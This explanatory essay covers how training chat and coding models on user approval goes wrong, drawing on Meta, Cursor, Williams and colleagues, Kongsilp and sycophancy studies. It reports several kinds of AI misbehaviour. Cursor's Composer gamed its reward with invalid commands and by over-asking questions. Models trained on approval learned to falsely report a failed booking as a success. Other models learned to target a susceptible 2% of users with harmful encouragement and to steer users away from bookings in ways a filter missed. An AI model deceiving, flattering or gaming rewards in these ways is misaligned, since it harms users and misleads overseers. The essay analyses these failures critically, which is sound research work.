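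Version 12 and HH failed in different ways. Version 12 scored well on the reward model, but people used it less, and an ordinary A/B test revealed the problem within a week. People used HH more, so its A/B test supported the launch. Because an A/B test measures engagement, it can show that a reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but not that engagement has stopped reflecting what is good for users.

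### Four problems with user signals

Meta's researchers also examined whether they could use predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversation as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. These predictions looked promising at first because they mostly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. But the researchers decided against using them as rewards, citing the failure of version 12 and four biases in the signals.

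One bias comes from when people give ratings. Suppose a user asks for help planning a holiday. A good assistant might first ask about her budget. She answers without rating the question, then gives the finished plan a thumbs-up. A model trained on her ratings will learn to guess the budget and produce a long plan straight away, because she rated only the plan.

People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters are saying thank you and good night. The rating may be for the whole conversation, but training attaches it to the last message. Those messages often contain pleasantries and flattery, so the model learns to produce more of both. The researchers compare this to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

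The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varies with what people are doing. Suppose romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, and requests for pictures get two. A reward model can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising romance, without learning what makes a romantic answer good. A chat model trained on its scores might steer other conversations towards romance.

Finally, the reward models gave too much weight to the mood of the earlier conversation. They predicted a thumbs-up for almost any reply to a user who was already delighted, and gave little credit to a good reply when the user was already annoyed.

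All of these biases can arise even when users have good judgement. The woman planning a holiday was right to like her plan, but her rating was about something larger than one message. Treating it as a rating of that message alone is an error, and collecting more ratings from equally sensible people would repeat it. The problem with HH was at least partly different, because some people presumably did like being told that they were geniuses.

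Meta uses the predictions only to help choose training examples. This limits how far training can exploit the predictions, because the chat model learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't keep searching for whatever scores highest. A bias in choosing the examples will still affect what the model learns, but more slowly.

Changing the reward doesn't always correct a model's behaviour. Meta wanted its characters to use fewer emojis, so the researchers removed every emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, which meant emojis could no longer raise the score. Over 120 steps of training, the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. The researchers think the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations, so they now clean those up as well. The same could happen with flattery if a company trains a model on conversations in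 which an older version flattered people.

### What Meta didn't measure

Meta describes its product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being, but reports no measure of users' well-being and no survey asking whether they were glad of the time they had spent. Its annotators judged which answer was more engaging, not which was better for the reader.

Meta also tracked a long list of other qualities, including how often the model refused harmless requests, lectured people or wrote an unreadable wall of text. Improvements in these are probably good for users, but the list doesn't include sycophancy. Meta counts a rise in positive sentiment as an improvement, and the share of answers with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8. Some of this may be an improvement, since users don't want a character meant to be cheerful to sound gloomy, but a model that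 was becoming more sycophantic would produce the same rise.

Meta's best evidence of giving people what they want is probably the improvement in how well its characters followed instructions. Users describe the character they would like to talk to, which directly states a preference. Version 2 violated its character's instructions 26.6% of the time in deliberately awkward chats with staff and specialists, and version 8 did so 5.8% of the time. Another language model judged the violations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall this large is convincing.

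Engagement is a better proxy for what users want from Meta's chat characters than from a general assistant. Someone who keeps messaging a pirate character is probably still having fun, while someone who has to send ChatGPT another message about how to descale a kettle probably got a poor answer. But the characters also include romantic partners, and a lonely user may keep messaging one long after he wishes he had stopped.

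### Learning from accepted code

Whether programmers accept a suggested edit is a signal that is harder to influence through flattery. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes how Cursor trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing a key or ignores it and keeps typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect enough responses for the next training step within two hours.

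An irrelevant suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It could give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

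This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion when p is below that. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 300 out of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 out of 790, and the number they rejected would fall from 700 to 487. The new model would have looked worse by a crude measure of engagement, such as the number of suggestions shown.

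Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The signals include whether Composer's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. In an A/B test, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but the signals are quite close to the programmer's goal of working code, since she will usually have to remove a bad edit.

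Composer still learned to exploit flaws in how it was scored. It carries out tasks by issuing commands, such as one to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, so Composer was not penalized for failing a task if it had issued one. Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid commands as failures.

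The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the rate of editing began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs signals, by contrast, discouraged useful questions. In both cases the bias came from how the developers turned behaviour into a score, since neither company's users had asked for more or fewer questions.

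The Cursor team argues that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get something done will object. This is persuasive for broken commands but less so for flattery, because a user who enjoys an undeserved compliment has nothing to object to. A programmer can run her code and see that it fails, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave his job may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

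Accepted code can also be a misleading signal. A programmer in a hurry may accept a suggestion that looks right but contains a security flaw, and the flaw will stay in her code because she hasn't noticed it. Cursor doesn't report how many bugs its models' edits introduce, so some of the improvement may come from code that only looks more convincing. As agents take on longer tasks, the team expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

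## Studies of what user approval rewards in an assistant

OpenAI and Meta changed many things at once when they tuned their chat products, so their accounts don't show what effect training on users' approval had by itself. Researchers can isolate that effect by training a model only on approval, or by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that argues. The results suggest that approval is a useful signal when users can see whether the assistant did what they asked. When they can't, or when they want advice about their own lives, approval often rewards the assistant for telling them what they want to hear.

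### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model. The method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

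They tried this in four settings where they expected approval to be a bad guide.

| Setting | What earns approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking failed | Report a success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user tries it and enjoys it at first | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
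| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in several Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote users who rewarded harm, so it is not surprising that the model became harmful. It is more surprising that its safety training gave way so quickly, because the original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. The booking result is the hardest to dismiss as artificial, because those users reacted as almost anyone would. They couldn't see the booking system's error message, so they were pleased to hear that they had a ticket and annoyed to hear that they didn't.

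### Targeting a susceptible 2%

Most people who tell a chatbot they are tempted to take drugs again probably don't want to be encouraged to do it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users approved of harmful answers. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice.

To see why training leads there, suppose ordinary users approve of 60% of frank answers and 10% of encouraging ones, while susceptible users approve of 40% of frank answers and 90% of encouraging ones.

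| How the model behaves | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 60% | 40% | 59.6% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouraging only with susceptible users | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the model's ratings, but a model that encourages only susceptible users and is frank with the rest gets slightly higher ratings than one that is frank with everyone. An A/B test of the selective model would show approval rising by one percentage point. The susceptible users would be very pleased, and ordinary users would have nothing to complain about because the model would still be frank with them.

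To target people, a model needs some clue about who they are. In the experiment, each conversation came with a short description of the user, and descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the researchers removed the word "gullible" and similar hints. A real assistant could find such clues in the conversation or in its memory of earlier conversations. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

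### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model's behaviour in therapy conversations improved little. Its scores on standard safety tests did improve, so the added examples made a harmful model look safer.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and discard the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success. The model instead learned to steer people away from booking in ways that looked harmless to the filter, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

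Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often gave the trained models about the same scores as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ at all. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before launches, but a general test could miss the behaviour if it contains none of the clues that trigger it. Checking the model's answers to users like those in its training data would be more likely to reveal the behaviour, but only the developer has that data.

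The researchers also let a model write private reasoning before replying. In it, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. The reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit, but rarely an openly harmful motive. Such text may not reflect how a model produces its answers.

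### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that a model can learn a harmful way to win approval through ordinary training and use it only on a small group of users, but not how many real people would reward such answers, or how often. Williams and colleagues concede that their risky-choice setting is unrealistic, because every user who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it at first. The models that played the users were also consistent, whereas real people leave most answers unrated and some press the wrong button. This would make a pattern among 2% of real users harder to learn in training.

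Better evidence will be hard to get, because testing this on the public would mean deliberately training a chatbot that might encourage drug use. There is some evidence from safer tasks. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on people's judgements led models to mislead them about the answers to factual and coding questions. ChatGPT's April 2025 update is probably a real, milder example of the same problem.

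### Corrections from real conversations

User reactions can also make a model better. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin and colleagues used what people write to a chatbot to train a small Llama model in two ways. In the first, the model revises a disappointing answer using the user's next message, and training favours the revision over the original. In the second, a reward model scores answers using what the user's earlier conversations show about her.

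People preferred the first version's answers to the original model's 72.6% of the time, and the second version's 74.0% of the time. The revisions improved personalisation most, and the reward model improved instruction following most. Training on this feedback also improved the model's reasoning.

A written reply probably works better than a rating because it contains more information. If a user asks for a dinner recipe, gets one with bacon and replies that she is vegetarian, her reply makes clear what to change. A thumbs-down could be a reaction to the bacon, the length or the chatty introduction.

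The win rates measure which answer people prefer, so a model that had learned to flatter might also score well. The improvement in reasoning is better evidence, since flattery doesn't help a model solve problems that have a correct answer.

### When polite thanks become lessons

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from feedback for weeks. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on purchases it had never practised, scoring it from 0 to 100.

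The model's score began at about 13. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose to 62 within a week, and in the one run that lasted a year it was still 61 on the last day. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Letting it read the user's comments as well didn't help. In runs of that version lasting a year, the average score ended at 5.

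A separate judge model that read only the users' reactions did better at first. Then Kongsilp made the simulated users behave more like people, who are often polite about failure. One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the assistant bought nothing. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score, so the assistant trained on its failure. Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, because a few such examples had taught the assistant to stop buying things.

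Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, ignoring thanks for the effort, sarcasm, vague replies and silence. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous judge. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the model's score of 63 when it learned from true outcomes.

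These runs still declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were wrong. The stricter judge accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the outcomes. The small number of lessons may explain the decline, but other runs held their gains for two weeks with even fewer, and Kongsilp does not settle on a cause.

Reading people correctly also doesn't help if they are mistaken. In another experiment, the model handled customer service requests, and customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether it had completed them. One customer who wanted to cancel all their flights thanked the agent warmly, although it hadn't finished the job. The judge interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A slightly larger model trained on those conversations fell from completing 23% of its test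 tasks to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the completion rate, to 13%, so bad feedback may account for only part of the fall. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the two training methods could be due to chance.

The experiments used tiny models and simulated users, and nearly all of the improvement in the shop came from learning to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can learn someone's taste, but they do show how much damage a few wrong lessons can cause early on. Of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less.

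### Why some feedback works

Kongsilp's customers and the ticket buyers in Williams and colleagues' experiment both approved of failures because they couldn't check the result. A vegetarian, by contrast, can see that a recipe contains bacon, and a programmer can run the code that Cursor suggests. When users can check the result, their complaints are likely to be about real faults, and training on those complaints tends to help.

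Filtering can make feedback more reliable, depending on what the filter checks. Kongsilp's best judge discarded reactions it rated as poor evidence. Williams and colleagues' filter checked answers for harm, but user approval was still the reward for every answer that passed. Training could therefore produce other ways of winning approval, such as the question about the weather. Neither filter can supply information that the user never had.

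Advice about people's lives is hard to evaluate. If a man asks whether to leave his wife, he may clearly approve of the answer, but his approval reflects how the answer made him feel, and the developer has no database to check whether it was right.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Experiments on real people have mostly used conversations of this kind. The Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people each discussed one of their own relationship problems with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated what they thought, one challenged it, and the third was a popular chatbot with no special instructions.

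People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

A company that chose between these chatbots by asking users whether they would come back would pick the validating one, though it is less certain that this is the worse chatbot. Hall and Hart measured whether people felt they had learned, and didn't test what they knew or whether they handled the problem better afterwards. People may also write more to a chatbot that disagrees simply because they have to defend themselves. And each person had only one conversation, so someone who found the challenging chatbot tiresome might have come to value it after a month.

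People in an A/B test see only one version, but an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) let people compare three. The 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance.

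The reasons people gave are more informative than the vote. Those who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. So people seem to know roughly what they are getting, and many prefer being understood. The title refers to a drawback they may not foresee, which is that other people start to seem like harder work.

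Agreement also changes opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Disagreeable chatbots aren't necessarily better guides, since people who are certain can also be right, and a chatbot that always disagrees will talk some people out of true beliefs. But if users give higher ratings to agreement, an assistant trained on those ratings would tend to push people further in the direction they already lean.

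### Advice about other people

When a chatbot flatters someone about a personal quarrel, it can harm somebody who never uses it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that AI models endorsed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. According to Stanford University (2026), the models often did so even when the person described something harmful or illegal.

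Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to use the chatbot again. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister over their mother's care. She leaves the conversation feeling better and gives it a thumbs-up, but her sister won't get an apology. Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave out the effect on the sister, because she wasn't the one using the chatbot.

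Tappin objects in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that whether the chatbot did harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Without either, the woman might have phoned a friend who also took her side, or gone to bed furious. This is a good reason not to conclude that chatbots in general are making people's quarrels worse. It matters less to a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot that people will use anyway, because the experiment made the right comparison for that decision.

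### A month of conversations

A month-long study by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that return visits would eventually show when users have tired of a flattering assistant that they first rated highly. Psychologists distinguish wanting something, the pull towards it, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he barely enjoys. In the study, wanting and liking an assistant diverged over the month. A return visit is a sign of wanting, so a company that relied on return visits would miss a decline in how much users liked the assistant.

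*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, 2025) describes a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

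The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence on the chatbot. Impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also had worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic while participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk for longer. People who saw ChatGPT as a friend were more likely to suffer ill effects, but this is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how people saw it. Any result about voice or topic that depends on how much people used ChatGPT is partly a correlation too.

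*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) draws on the same 28-day trial. When participants had to discuss personal matters, more than 40% of their conversations involved emotional support, a far higher share than when they could talk about anything. According to the paper's full title, support from AI is better only when people choose it, but it shifts their preferences even when they don't. This favours giving people a choice, but it also makes it harder to treat their later choices as evidence of what they wanted all along, because the conversations helped to form those choices.

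### What people rate highly in real use

OpenAI's researchers also used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations showed no signs of emotional engagement. Even among the heaviest users of the voice feature, these signs were common only in a small group, whose members were more likely to agree that ChatGPT was a friend. These correlations don't establish whether heavy use led people to see ChatGPT as a friend or the reverse. OpenAI notes that such a small group may not be noticeable in averages across the platform, much like the susceptible 2% in the training experiment.

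In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, for signs that the assistant might weaken users' judgement by confirming a false belief, telling them what to value, or scripting a message that they then send as their own. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting a user's beliefs about the world, occurred in roughly one in 1,300 conversations.

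Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this potential than to others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the assistant's values or scripted messages, and some of these users expressed regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

These findings are correlational, since nobody randomly assigned people to receive such answers. Few people rate conversations, and another model classified which ones were worrying. Still, the reversal suggests that people can recognise bad advice once they have lived with the result. This supports asking for ratings later instead of on the spot, though later ratings wouldn't help the people with false beliefs, who still hadn't found out they were wrong.

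### The case for giving people what they like

Lee objects to concluding from these studies that a good assistant should argue more, because not every conversation is for learning and a chatbot that starts with counterarguments can be cruel to someone having a hard day. A man whose dog has just died doesn't need counterarguments. If he likes a warm reply, comes back the next evening and is glad a year later that he had someone to talk to, then his choices, his words and his considered view are all consistent. The people who picked the sycophantic assistant because it understood them may have wanted that kind of warmth.

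People look for comfort and make decisions in the same conversations. Lee cites a Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the advice was sycophantic or the decisions were bad.

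Warmth can also make an assistant less accurate. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that warmer chatbots were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, particularly when users had revealed that they were vulnerable. But warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict, since a kind friend can still say that a planned shop won't make money. In some cases, an instruction may be enough to keep warmth from reducing accuracy. Lee describes a test of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with deluded users. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of answers that endorsed a delusion by 73.8%, though nobody has yet shown that the instruction protects real people.

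Ratings also catch real mistakes, which is why OpenAI used them. In Kongsilp's first experiment, one judge accepted only attempts that the simulated user had clearly praised. It accepted at most seven attempts in two weeks, and none were failures. In three of the five runs, these were enough to bring the model close to the score it reached by learning from true outcomes.

Developers who overrule their users also substitute their own taste for the users'. Engineers who enjoy an argument may build an assistant that argues, and feel sure it is good for people. The users who found GPT-5 cold were not obviously wrong about what they wanted from a chatbot, even if the model was safer. The challenging chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment made people think harder about their relationships, which wasn't necessarily what they had come for.

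Going back to paid annotators doesn't solve the problem either. Lee cites work by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that human judges also tended to prefer answers that matched the opinion in the question, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. An annotator has less at stake than the man with the pebble shop, and a model can't tailor its flattery to her. But she reads quickly, about a business she will never see, so she can easily mistake a confident answer that agrees with the question for a good one.
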